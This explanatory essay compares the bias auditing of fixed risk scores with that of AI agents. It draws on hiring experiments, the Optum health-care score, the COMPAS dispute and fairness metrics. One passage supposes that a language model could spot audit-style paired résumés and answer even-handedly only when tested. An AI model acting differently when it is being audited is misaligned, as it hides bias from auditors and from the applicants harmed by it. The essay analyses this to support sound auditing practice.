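# Are AI agents as easy to audit for bias as fixed scoring models?

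## The claim and the systems it is applied to

A bias audit examines whether a decision-maker treats groups of people differently. The decision-maker can be a hiring manager, a judge or software. The auditor is usually an outsider, such as a researcher, a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer. The auditor wants to know whether race, sex or another protected trait changes the decisions, and whether any attempt to correct that has worked.

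Between 2018 and 2020, a small group of American economists, computer scientists and lawyers argued that decisions are easier to audit for bias when software makes them. They had in mind fixed scoring models, which turn a set list of inputs (age, past costs, past arrests) into one score, the same way every time until someone retrains them. Employers, lenders and hospitals can now give the same decisions to AI agents, which work from ordinary text, use tools and keep notes. An agent's output can depend on the wording of a request.

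### Two studies of discrimination

The best-known statement of the argument is a newspaper column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019). It compares two studies that Mullainathan, an economist, had co-written, one of hiring managers and one of a computer program.

The hiring study, Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), was a field experiment. The researchers took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names, and swapped schools and employers between Boston and Chicago to disguise the owners. They used Massachusetts birth records to pick first names that were much more common among white or among African-American babies, and dropped those that people in a street survey did not readily match to a race. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements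 for sales, clerical and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose which résumé in each pair carried the African-American-sounding name. They set up voice mailboxes to receive employers' replies.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés. Those with white-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45%, so a white-sounding name brought 50% more callbacks, about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American-sounding names. Because they assigned the names at random, nothing else about the applicants can explain the gap. They acknowledge that a name only suggests a race, that some employers may have missed the hint, and that the experiment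 measured callbacks rather than hiring.

A more important limit for auditing is that the study provides very weak evidence about any one employer. Employers favoured the white applicants in 111 of the advertisements and the Black applicants in 46, and in most of the rest nobody got a call. This is strong evidence about employers as a whole, but a manager who phoned one applicant out of four may have had some passing reason, and the researchers could not rerun the same choice. Mullainathan wrote in the column that bias on average did not show that any one firm was at fault. Nor did it suggest a remedy, since training against implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

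The program in the other study was a risk score that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted spending, and because less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it understated how ill the Black patients were. Mullainathan called that audit a "statistical exercise", much like asking the program about a patient hundreds of thousands of times. His team and the manufacturer both later built a corrected version.

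### Why software should be easier to question

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, turned the contrast into a legal argument. It starts from the difficulty of proving that a person discriminated. People accused of discrimination may lie, and a large body of psychology suggests that they often do not know their own reasons. Statistics about a whole population do not settle an individual case either. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black defendant under sentence of death showed that Georgia imposed the penalty at a higher rate when the offender was Black and the victim white, but the US Supreme Court still required proof of discrimination in his own case.

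Kleinberg and colleagues concede that software is opaque in that nobody can work out what a program will do by reading its code. But they argue that running the program is enough to audit it for bias, and that nobody can do the equivalent with a manager.

Their account separates two programs that people often treat as one. The "screener" takes one person's details and returns a prediction, such as expected sales or the risk of missing a court date. The "trainer" produces the screener from past cases. To run the trainer, someone must choose an outcome to predict, a set of candidate inputs, and a training procedure with its sample of past cases. The screener then follows mechanically from those choices. So if the screener rates women lower than men, an auditor can trace the gap to one of the choices or to real differences between the groups that arose outside the decision. An auditor can also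 rerun the training on the same data and check whether the firm's screener is suspiciously worse than it should be.

An auditor can test what-if questions on the screener directly by scoring an applicant's record, changing one entry, and scoring it again. Because the screener is a fixed function, any difference between the two scores comes from that entry. In his March 2019 talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan (2019) contrasted this with asking a personnel manager what would have happened if Brendan's résumé had belonged to Jamal. The manager may not know the answer or may not be willing to give it.

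A hypothetical court case in the journal version of their article shows how the difference might matter. A real estate firm has hired few women. It says it values work experience, which its male applicants have more of, and the plaintiff says this is a pretext. If human managers made the decisions, the dispute may end there unless someone makes a damaging admission on the stand. If the firm had used a scoring model, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, the plaintiff's experts could ask for the screener, the trainer and the data. They might find that the model treats otherwise similar men and women alike, but that its target, first-year sales, puts women at a disadvantage. They might then show that using sales over two years instead would remove the disadvantage at almost no cost to the firm. US law calls this kind of harm disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice falls harder on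 one group and needs a justification. The case is tidy because it is invented, but a statistician could carry out each step with a stored model.

*Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), a shorter article by the same four authors, attributes the whole advantage to specificity. People can hire "good workers" without ever saying what they mean by that, while whoever builds a score has to write down a definition.

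### The conditions

All four thought that the advantage required safeguards. In the column, Mullainathan wrote that it depended on "proper regulation", which he said the United States lacked. He wanted firms to store everything that went into a model, including the data used to build and test it, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine the records. Kleinberg and colleagues add that outsiders must be able to experiment with the stored model, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect.

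They also limited the framework, in a way that readers of the column could easily miss, to cases where the trainer, the screener and the training data are "fixed, stored objects that can be inspected". This excludes web search and online advertising, where the trainer runs constantly and the version that made a given decision may not have been saved. They added in a footnote that other kinds of algorithm need their own analysis. In his talk, Mullainathan narrowed the claim further, to decisions that rest on predicting one measurable outcome. That includes bail, where by law the judge has to estimate only the risk of flight and, in some states, the danger to the public, but not parole, where the risk of a new offence is one consideration among several. When a listener asked about systems that keep learning from new data, he answered that the function changes but the written objective stays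 the same, and that storage is a serious difficulty only at the extreme, as with Google's search engine.

So the claim in its careful form never covered language models, but others have since extended it. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), the American law professors Kim and Eisler argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms, explicitly including systems such as ChatGPT, better than it suits the people for whom Congress and the courts designed it. Their reasons are that algorithms apply the same criteria to every input, that their outputs are reproducible, and that they are "flat", meaning that one process with one set of weights produces the decision, whereas a manager is influenced by moods, habits and office culture. If they are right, the 2019 argument needs little revision.

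### Five properties to check

The original argument depends on five properties of a fixed score. Its proponents stated some of them explicitly and had little reason to mention the others.

1. The function stays fixed. An auditor who tests it today learns how it will decide tomorrow.
2. The inputs are a known, short list. The auditor can see whether race is on it, and can look for stand-ins such as a neighbourhood.
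3. Anyone with access can query the function at will, and it answers the same way each time. One changed entry therefore gives a clean comparison.
4. It does not react to a test. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to work in secret, since managers who knew of the experiment might have behaved better than usual. A score returns the same number whoever asks for it.
5. One correction applies everywhere. Once the manufacturer replaces the formula, every hospital that installs the update has the new one.

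A scoring model can lack one of these properties and still have the others. For example, a model that is retrained every night lacks only the first, and its owner can fix this by storing each night's version.

### Language models and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that responds to text with text. The model computes a probability for each possible next word fragment based on all the text it has so far. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats. The prompt is the instruction a user or company gives the model. The context is everything the model takes in before it answers, including the prompt.

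An agent is a language model given instructions, tools and often memory so that it can take actions over one or more steps. A scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools and memory and runs the steps in order. Suppose a firm gives an agent a job description and 200 applications and asks for a shortlist of ten. The agent opens the files, looks up former employers on the web, consults notes it saved during the last round of hiring, and writes to the candidates on its list.

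Kim and Eisler point out that a trained model runs on fixed weights, the numbers set by training. This is correct as long as the supplier doesn't change the model. But the firm's agent can change even when the weights don't, because someone can reword the prompt at any time and the agent's notes grow with every vacancy. The supplier may also put a newer model behind the same product name. An audit finished in March may therefore not apply to the agent the firm is using in May.

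The agent's inputs are even harder to list. A scoring model for the same job might have twenty columns, which an auditor could go through in a morning. The agent takes in whatever the web search returned and whole documents, where a hobby, a turn of phrase or the name of a church can hint at race or religion. There may be no list of variables to give an auditor. Lending regulators met a milder form of this problem earlier. They ask lenders for the variables behind a decision and the weight of each, and *Financial regulation in the age of the platform economy* calls it an open question whether that method can still work once AI systems keep changing both.

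An auditor can still swap the name Brendan for Jamal and run the agent again, but the agent may give a different answer even when nothing is swapped. Kim and Eisler reply that a language model draws from a "fixed distribution", so single answers vary while the pattern over many of them stays stable and testable. They cite a study in which prominent models scored about 361,000 résumés and showed consistent racial and gender disparities. (Elsewhere in the essay they call the outputs of algorithms deterministic, which fits a score but, by their own account, does not fit a language model.) Their reply works if the context stays the same. The auditor then has to compare the average of many runs on *x* with the average of many runs on *x*′, which requires more runs but only ordinary statistics. However, a new prompt brings a new distribution, and the gap between the averages may not be the same.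 In a task with many steps, an early random choice also changes the information the agent receives later.

A fixed scoring model cannot react to being tested, because none of its inputs could indicate that an auditor is present. For a language model, the test is part of the context. Two job applications that are identical except for the name look much like those in published experiments on hiring discrimination, which may well be in the model's training text. The model could give an even-handed answer to such a pair but not to the messier applications it receives in ordinary use.

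Finally, corrections are easy to distribute, because a supplier that changes a model changes it for every customer who uses that version. No training course for managers reaches nearly as far. The effect of the change in each setting is less certain. The makers of the health-care score corrected it by changing what it predicted. A language model that ranks applicants has no target specified for that task, so its owner adds an instruction to the prompt, alters the model's internal workings or trains it further on chosen examples. Any of these might remove the bias from résumé screening in English but leave it in loan decisions, or in screening the same résumés with a different prompt.

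### Easier than what?

An agent's ease of auditing can be compared with that of a fixed score or that of the person who would otherwise decide, and people often confuse the two comparisons. An agent could do worse than a score on all five properties and still be far easier to examine than a hiring manager. Managers are inconsistent too, and their judgments vary with the time of day and the order of the applications. They take in everything about an applicant, behave better when observed, and remember the first résumé when shown a matching one. Bertrand and Mullainathan could usually send each employer only four résumés, whereas an auditor with access to one firm's agent could submit all 4,870 résumés from their study and then submit them again.

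Kim and Eisler compare agents almost entirely with human decision-makers, so evidence that agents are noisier than scores does not refute them. Similarly, showing that agents are easier to test than managers would not restore the clean tracing of causes that Kleinberg and colleagues described, which needs a stored trainer and a written target. The relevant comparison depends on what the agent replaces. A hospital that replaces a risk score with an agent may lose a kind of scrutiny it already had, whereas a firm whose managers skimmed résumés and went by feel had very little of that scrutiny to begin with.

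## Auditing and correcting a fixed risk score

The health-care score in Mullainathan's column is the strongest example in favor of auditing software. Outsiders found a racial bias in a model that hospitals were using, traced it to one design choice, and removed most of it in a trial on the manufacturer's national data. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the work in enough detail to follow each step.

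Health systems use the score to help select patients for expensive care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The paper does not name the product, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identifies the seller as Optum. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme. If the score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received background information from the records and a prompt to consider enrolment.

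### The data

The researchers obtained records for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, covering 2013 to 2015. For each patient and year, they had the risk score, the previous year's insurance claims used to calculate it, and the diagnoses, test results and medical bills that followed. They also knew which outcome the manufacturer had trained the model to predict. Auditors of commercial software rarely get all of this. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that without it, researchers can show that a disparity exists but can only guess at the mechanism.

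The model's inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race. The what-if test from the 2019 legal argument would therefore have found nothing, because the record had no entry for race to change. An auditor could have changed a possible stand-in for race, such as type of insurance, but would not have known how much of the resulting change in the score was justified, so the researchers had to compare real patients.

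### Equal scores, unequal illness

If the score measures medical need, Black and white patients with the same score should be about equally ill in the following year. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

People who seldom see a doctor collect fewer diagnoses, so a count of diagnoses can understate how ill they are. The team therefore also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher. Based on earlier clinical research, the paper equates this gap to a 7.6% difference in mortality.

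The team then checked the score against the outcome the manufacturer had chosen, the patient's total medical cost in the next year. By that standard the score was nearly fair. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both results arise from a gap in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. The paper suggests reasons including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own attitudes. Whatever the reasons, the gap means that, in the paper's words, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health." An auditor who tested only how well the model predicted costs would have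 passed it.

### Changing the target

To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models. They used the same inputs and method for each and changed only the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
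|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. But the model trained on illness was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters because one aim of the programme is to save money.

The paper's abstract reports a larger rise in the Black share of patients who qualify automatically, from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the two patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are unknown when a score is calculated, so it measures the size of the problem, not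 the effect of the new label.

The team contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis. The company repeated the work on its national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced future cost as the prediction target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

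This largely fits the 2019 argument. The bias came from an explicit choice, which the company could undo without working out how the model combined its inputs. But the new index was likely to do well, because it partly predicts health and the researchers measured its success by a count of illnesses. The 84% figure does not show whether any hospital enrolled different patients.

Doctors in the study made many of the final decisions, with more information than the score alone. They corrected very little of the bias, though they could have corrected much of it. The patients who entered the programme were 19.2% Black. A random draw of patients with the same scores would have been 18.3% Black, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

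### Three ways to measure a gap

Obermeyer and colleagues had to choose among several measures of bias. A small invented example shows how the common ones work. Suppose a court scores 100 defendants from each of two groups as high or low risk, holds the high scorers in jail until trial, and later learns who would have been arrested again. (A real court could not learn this about the people it held.)

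| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, arrested again | 30 | 15 |
| High score, not arrested again | 20 | 10 |
| Low score, arrested again | 10 | 15 |
| Low score, not arrested again | 40 | 60 |

Calibration by group means that people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. If S is the score, Y = 1 means a new arrest and G is the group, then for every score s:

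P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

In the example, 30 of 50 high scorers in group A and 15 of 25 in group B were arrested again, which is 60% in both groups. Among low scorers, 10 of 50 in group A and 15 of 75 in group B were arrested again, which is 20% in both. The score is therefore perfectly calibrated by group.

Error rates start from the outcome and look back at the score:

False positive rate = high scorers not arrested again ÷ everyone not arrested again

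False negative rate = low scorers arrested again ÷ everyone arrested again

The false positive rate is 20 ÷ 60, or 33%, in group A and 10 ÷ 70, or 14%, in group B, so a harmless member of group A is more than twice as likely to be jailed as a harmless member of group B. The false negative rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, in group A and 15 ÷ 30, or 50%, in group B.

The impact ratio ignores outcomes and compares only decisions:

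Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Here the favourable decision is release. The court releases 50% of group A and 75% of group B, so the ratio for group A is 0.50 ÷ 0.75, or 0.67. In US practice, a value below 0.8 is a warning, and New York City's hiring-audit law uses the same ratio. It is the easiest measure to calculate because an auditor can do so on the day of the decision, without waiting for outcomes. Because it doesn't use outcomes, it cannot show whether a gap reflects a real difference in risk.

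### The COMPAS dispute

The invented score passes one test and fails the others. The same thing happened to a real score in 2016, and the dispute that followed shows why it can be harder to reach a fair verdict on a score than to measure it accurately.

COMPAS is a questionnaire-based score, made by the company Northpointe, that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County. It matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) reports the results for 7,214 defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who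 were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same thing for both groups. Both sides were right about the numbers. Northpointe's claim is supported by ProPublica's own tables, which show that police later rearrested 63% of the Black defendants with medium or high scores and 59% of the white ones.

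They also could not both have been satisfied. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves it with one equation. Write p for a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Write PPV for the positive predictive value, the share of high scorers who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people there are FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives and (1 − FNR) × p × N true positives, and the ratio of these two numbers must equal (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Rearranging gives:

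FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both match. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

To match the two groups' false positive rates in the invented table, the court could lower group A's rate to 14% by picking 29 of that group's 50 high scorers at random and treating them as low risk. But then people treated as low risk would have a 35% chance of a new arrest in group A and 20% in group B, and the court would miss nearly 70% of the people in group A who reoffend. Chouldechova finds almost the same for COMPAS. If a high score has to mean the same chance of reoffending in both groups, lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to white defendants' rate would raise Black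 defendants' false negative rate to about 70%.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a more general result for scores with many levels. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can approximately meet them only if it is close to one of those cases. The theorem covers any method of assigning risk, so a panel of judges who estimated probabilities would face the same conflict. But showing this for a particular judge would require numerical estimates from that judge.

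Which measure should count depends on how the decision affects people. Someone who reads a score wants it to mean the same for everybody, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about false positives. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule in which a high score adds a fixed penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is then the fixed penalty multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, if a high score added one year, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. She suggests that in some cases it may be better to give up equal predictive value, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group.

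Other researchers can check the facts in an audit of a fixed score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mishandled a cutoff date, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorted the predictive values but hardly changed the error rates that ProPublica had emphasised. Others could find the mistake because ProPublica had published the data.

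### How much to adjust for

A raw gap between groups may have a legitimate explanation, so auditors usually adjust for other facts about the people scored. Among people in the COMPAS data who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were 1.7 times higher. The adjusted figure is not necessarily the better measure of bias.

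*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can go wrong. Its legal example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most Black employees, and the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job. A statistician who compared Black and white employees with the same education would have found a much smaller gap, because that comparison treats the diploma rule as a good reason for refusing promotion, which is what the court had to decide. The economist and lawyer Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias, the opposite of the more familiar problem of leaving a relevant variable out.

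An auditor of the health-care score could make the same mistake. The score depends entirely on its inputs, which do not include race, so an auditor who adjusted for every input would correctly find that race had no direct effect but would miss the bias.

Risk-adjusted regression, the method that Jung and colleagues propose, adjusts only for the thing that could justify the decision. The auditor first uses all the available information to estimate each person's risk, or more generally the benefit of taking the action. For a police search, this is the probability that the person is carrying a weapon (W = 1) given everything recorded about them (X):

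R = P(W = 1 | X)

The auditor then fits a model in which the chance of a search depends on that risk and the person's group, and on nothing else:

P(search) = β(group) + β(risk) × R

The difference between two groups' β(group) terms is the risk-adjusted disparity. It estimates how much more often police search people in one group than people in the other who are equally likely to be armed. A person's neighbourhood or behaviour counts only to the extent that it predicts a weapon.

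Jung and colleagues applied this to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers had to fill in a form after each stop, recording details such as a "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements". They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, and found a weapon in 1.7% of frisks. The researchers trained a risk model on the stops from 2008 and 2009 and used it to examine the stops from 2010 and 2011.

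The raw gap was 13 to 14 percentage points. Adjusting for everything on the form cut it to 3 or 4. Adjusting only for risk raised it to about 15, because the white people officers stopped were somewhat more likely to have a weapon. The full adjustment had hidden most of the disparity because the form included details, such as "furtive movements", that varied with race but were poor predictors of a weapon.

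The method's main weakness is that its estimates of risk may be wrong, because officers see things that never reach the form and nobody knows what an unfrisked person was carrying. Jung and colleagues calculated how much such errors could change the disparity they measured. To choose a realistic amount of error, they deleted 20 items about the circumstances of the stop and estimated the risk again. Errors of that size would still leave a disparity of at least 7.5 points. The method also assumes that the gap between groups is the same at every level of risk, which was not true of Black and Hispanic people. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but at high risk the order reversed. Jung and colleagues say that the law has not settled what an auditor should conclude in that case.

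This convincing audit of human beings complicates the claim that people are hard to audit. It worked because thousands of officers made similar decisions and had to write down the circumstances of each one. It would be much weaker evidence against one officer, for the same reason that Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés were weak evidence against one employer. Since the method needs only decisions, records and outcomes, an auditor could also use it on an AI agent without access to its internal workings. Jung and colleagues expect such audits to find problems because nothing guarantees that a language model's hiring recommendations match valid estimates of how productive the applicants would be.

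### What a successful audit depends on

Fixed scores are repeatable, but the audits of the health-care score and COMPAS both depended on conditions that many scores do not meet.

Auditors need access to the records. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital that held the scores, claims and medical files, and ProPublica used Florida's unusually strong open-records law. Where neither route exists, a score that is easy to audit in principle can go unexamined for years. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before independent researchers evaluated it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw one alert at a time and could not have noticed the overall pattern.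 The evaluation concerned accuracy, but a racial disparity would have been at least as hard for them to spot.

An auditor also needs outcomes for the people the decision went against. The health-care audit had them, since patients get diagnoses and blood tests whether or not they join the programme. But an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have worked, and a court cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Records with this gap can distort in an unexpected direction. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes judges who discriminate by releasing only the safest Black defendants. The Black defendants they release would miss unusually few court dates, so a model trained on the people those judges released would rate Black defendants more favourably than the judges did.

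The recorded outcome may also be the wrong one to use. ProPublica, Northpointe and Chouldechova all used arrests, because nobody has a record of actual offending. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police clear 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people in the data who seem not to have reoffended may just not have been caught. If police catch one group more often than another, every measure in the invented table can be misleading, including calibration.

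Rambachan and colleagues separate the possible causes of a gap in average predictions with a short piece of accounting:

Gap in predictions = difference in base rates + difference in measurement error + difference in estimation error

Measurement error is the gap between the recorded outcome, such as cost, and the outcome that matters, such as illness. Estimation error is the model's failure to predict even the recorded outcome. A developer can work on both, but differences in base rates come from society, and changing the model does not remove them. The health-care score had a large difference in measurement error between groups and almost none in estimation error, which is why a new label helped so much. The medical files also happened to contain a better label already.

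Finding a better label does not always require a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) describes a method for comparing candidate labels and tests it on the health-cost case with a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. People still have to propose the candidate labels and measure them.

Where no good label exists, leaving out some inputs may help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 inputs and one with 128, which excluded past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases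 and selected more Black patients. The excluded inputs had mostly helped the full model predict spending.

The same team could not determine whether a defendant's neighbourhood helps to predict offending. It helps to predict arrest, partly because police patrol some places more heavily. But nobody has recorded the facts needed to tell whether it also helps to predict offending, so the researchers had to simulate them. Adding the neighbourhood improved the predictions of offending under some assumptions and made them worse under others. An auditor with unlimited access to the model would face the same uncertainty.

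### Did anyone adopt the corrected score?

The claim that software is easier to fix than people depends largely on how easily a corrected formula can be copied. For the health-care score, there seems to be no public evidence of how many hospitals switched to a corrected version, or of whether more Black patients entered the programmes as a result. Obermeyer and colleagues reported an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer and a goal of including the improvements in a future version. Optum told reporters that the cost model was highly predictive of cost, as intended, and that the product had other features for finding gaps in care. *Study Highlights Racial Bias in Optum Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (2019) reports that regulators in at least one state opened an investigation. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) still describes the new label as a remedy that the researchers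 had demonstrated.

Even after a hospital installs a corrected score, enrolment also depends on whether patients answer the phone, trust the caller and can make the appointments. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that health systems should therefore keep reporting who enrols, compared with who is ill.

Rambachan and colleagues suggest one reason a vendor might hesitate. Cost may have been a convenient stand-in for health that nobody thought hard about, in which case pointing out the mistake should be enough. But hospitals and insurers may really have wanted to predict cost, since they bear it. If so, the score was working as its buyers intended, and the audit revealed a conflict between their interests and the public's that more testing would not resolve.

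Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, still relies on cost prediction. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) describes the official formula, which predicts each person's cost for the next year from age, sex and diagnoses. In 2024 the government used it to adjust payments for at least 65 million people in Medicare and other insurance schemes. Cost is a more natural target here because the formula sets payments to insurers and care providers rather than choosing patients for treatment. But it can still perpetuate a history of lower spending on some groups. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) tested two ways to correct this on data from 4.4 million people. Both met their fair-spending targets for racial and ethnic minorities without making the formula less accurate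 overall. The researchers present the change as a feasible extension of the current formula, but the government would have to choose to adopt it.

Some corrections have gone further and removed an input instead of changing the target. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023) describes how American medical societies have moved to take race out of the formulas that doctors use. In 2023, a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided that doctors should no longer consider race when they interpret lung tests. For years, the old practice had left lung disease undiagnosed in Black patients. This correction came from a professional body whose members use the formula, whereas the health-care score belonged to a company, and the researchers who found its bias had no power to change it.

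## Defining the system under audit and getting access to it

An audit result applies to one system, so the auditor must first describe that system. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this in a sentence, because the health-care score was a single formula with a known list of inputs. Describing an AI agent may take several pages. Different companies control different parts of the agent, and some parts change from week to week.

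### What the auditor certifies

Suppose the firm that wants a shortlist of ten from 200 applications is hiring for a customer service job. If the firm uses a fixed scoring model, the auditor can certify the model file saved on 2 March 2026, the rules for filling in its twenty inputs from the application form, and the rule that the ten highest scores go forward. The auditor would also record the file's checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Whoever holds the file can later recompute the checksum to confirm that the firm still uses the audited model.

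The audit would lapse if the firm retrained the model, began counting internships as work experience, or lengthened the shortlist to twenty. It would not lapse just because different people applied, since the model would still score any given application as it did before. But a new mix of applicants can change the impact ratio, so the firm should recalculate it.

For an agent doing the same job, the specification might look like this:

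| Part | What the auditor writes down | A change that would void the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's version dated 1 September 2026 | The firm moves to the supplier's next version |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | A 600-word text asking for the ten applicants with the best experience and written English | Someone adds "and a good cultural fit" |
| Tools | A document reader, web search and an email account | The agent gains access to social media profiles |
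| Memory | A file of notes on earlier vacancies, empty on the day of the audit | The file fills with descriptions of past hires |
| Retrieved documents | The job description, the staff handbook and web pages about former employers | The handbook gains a page on the ideal employee |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (the amount of randomness) of 0.7, one run per vacancy | The firm runs the agent five times and combines the lists |
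| Surrounding software | Code that supplies applications in random order and sends the shortlist to a recruiter for approval | The code sorts applications by surname, or rejects people automatically |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the agent favours applications it reads early, sorting by surname could disadvantage ethnic groups whose names cluster late in the alphabet, even with the same model and prompt. Once the recruiter no longer approves the list, the agent's recommendation becomes the firm's decision.

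Strictly, the audit covers only the exact combination in the middle column, so it would no longer apply by the second vacancy, because the agent's notes would have grown. The firm could wipe the notes after each vacancy, but it would lose whatever use they had. Alternatively, the auditor could certify a range of systems by running the tests with an empty notes file and again with the notes from, say, ten past vacancies. The auditor would also have to test a range of job descriptions, because each vacancy brings a new one. This makes the test much larger, and someone still has to judge whether next year's notes resemble the ones tested.

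Starting from a claim can keep such an audit manageable. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, proposes building assessments around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. An employer might claim that, with a particular model and prompt, changing an applicant's name changes their chance of being shortlisted for clerical and customer-service jobs by less than two percentage points. An auditor can test that claim, and it clearly doesn't cover engineering jobs.

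A firm can record far more about an AI agent than about a hiring manager, because it can save the agent's prompt and notes as they stood on the day of a decision. It has no such record of what a manager was thinking.

### Changes the supplier makes

The firm controls its prompt but usually rents the model, which runs on the supplier's computers. The firm therefore cannot compute a checksum for the model and has to rely on the version name to identify it.

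Suppliers often offer a model under a general name, which points to whichever version they currently prefer, and under dated names that each point to one version. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of sensitive questions it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. A firm that had asked for plain "GPT-4" would have moved from the March version to the June one without doing anything.

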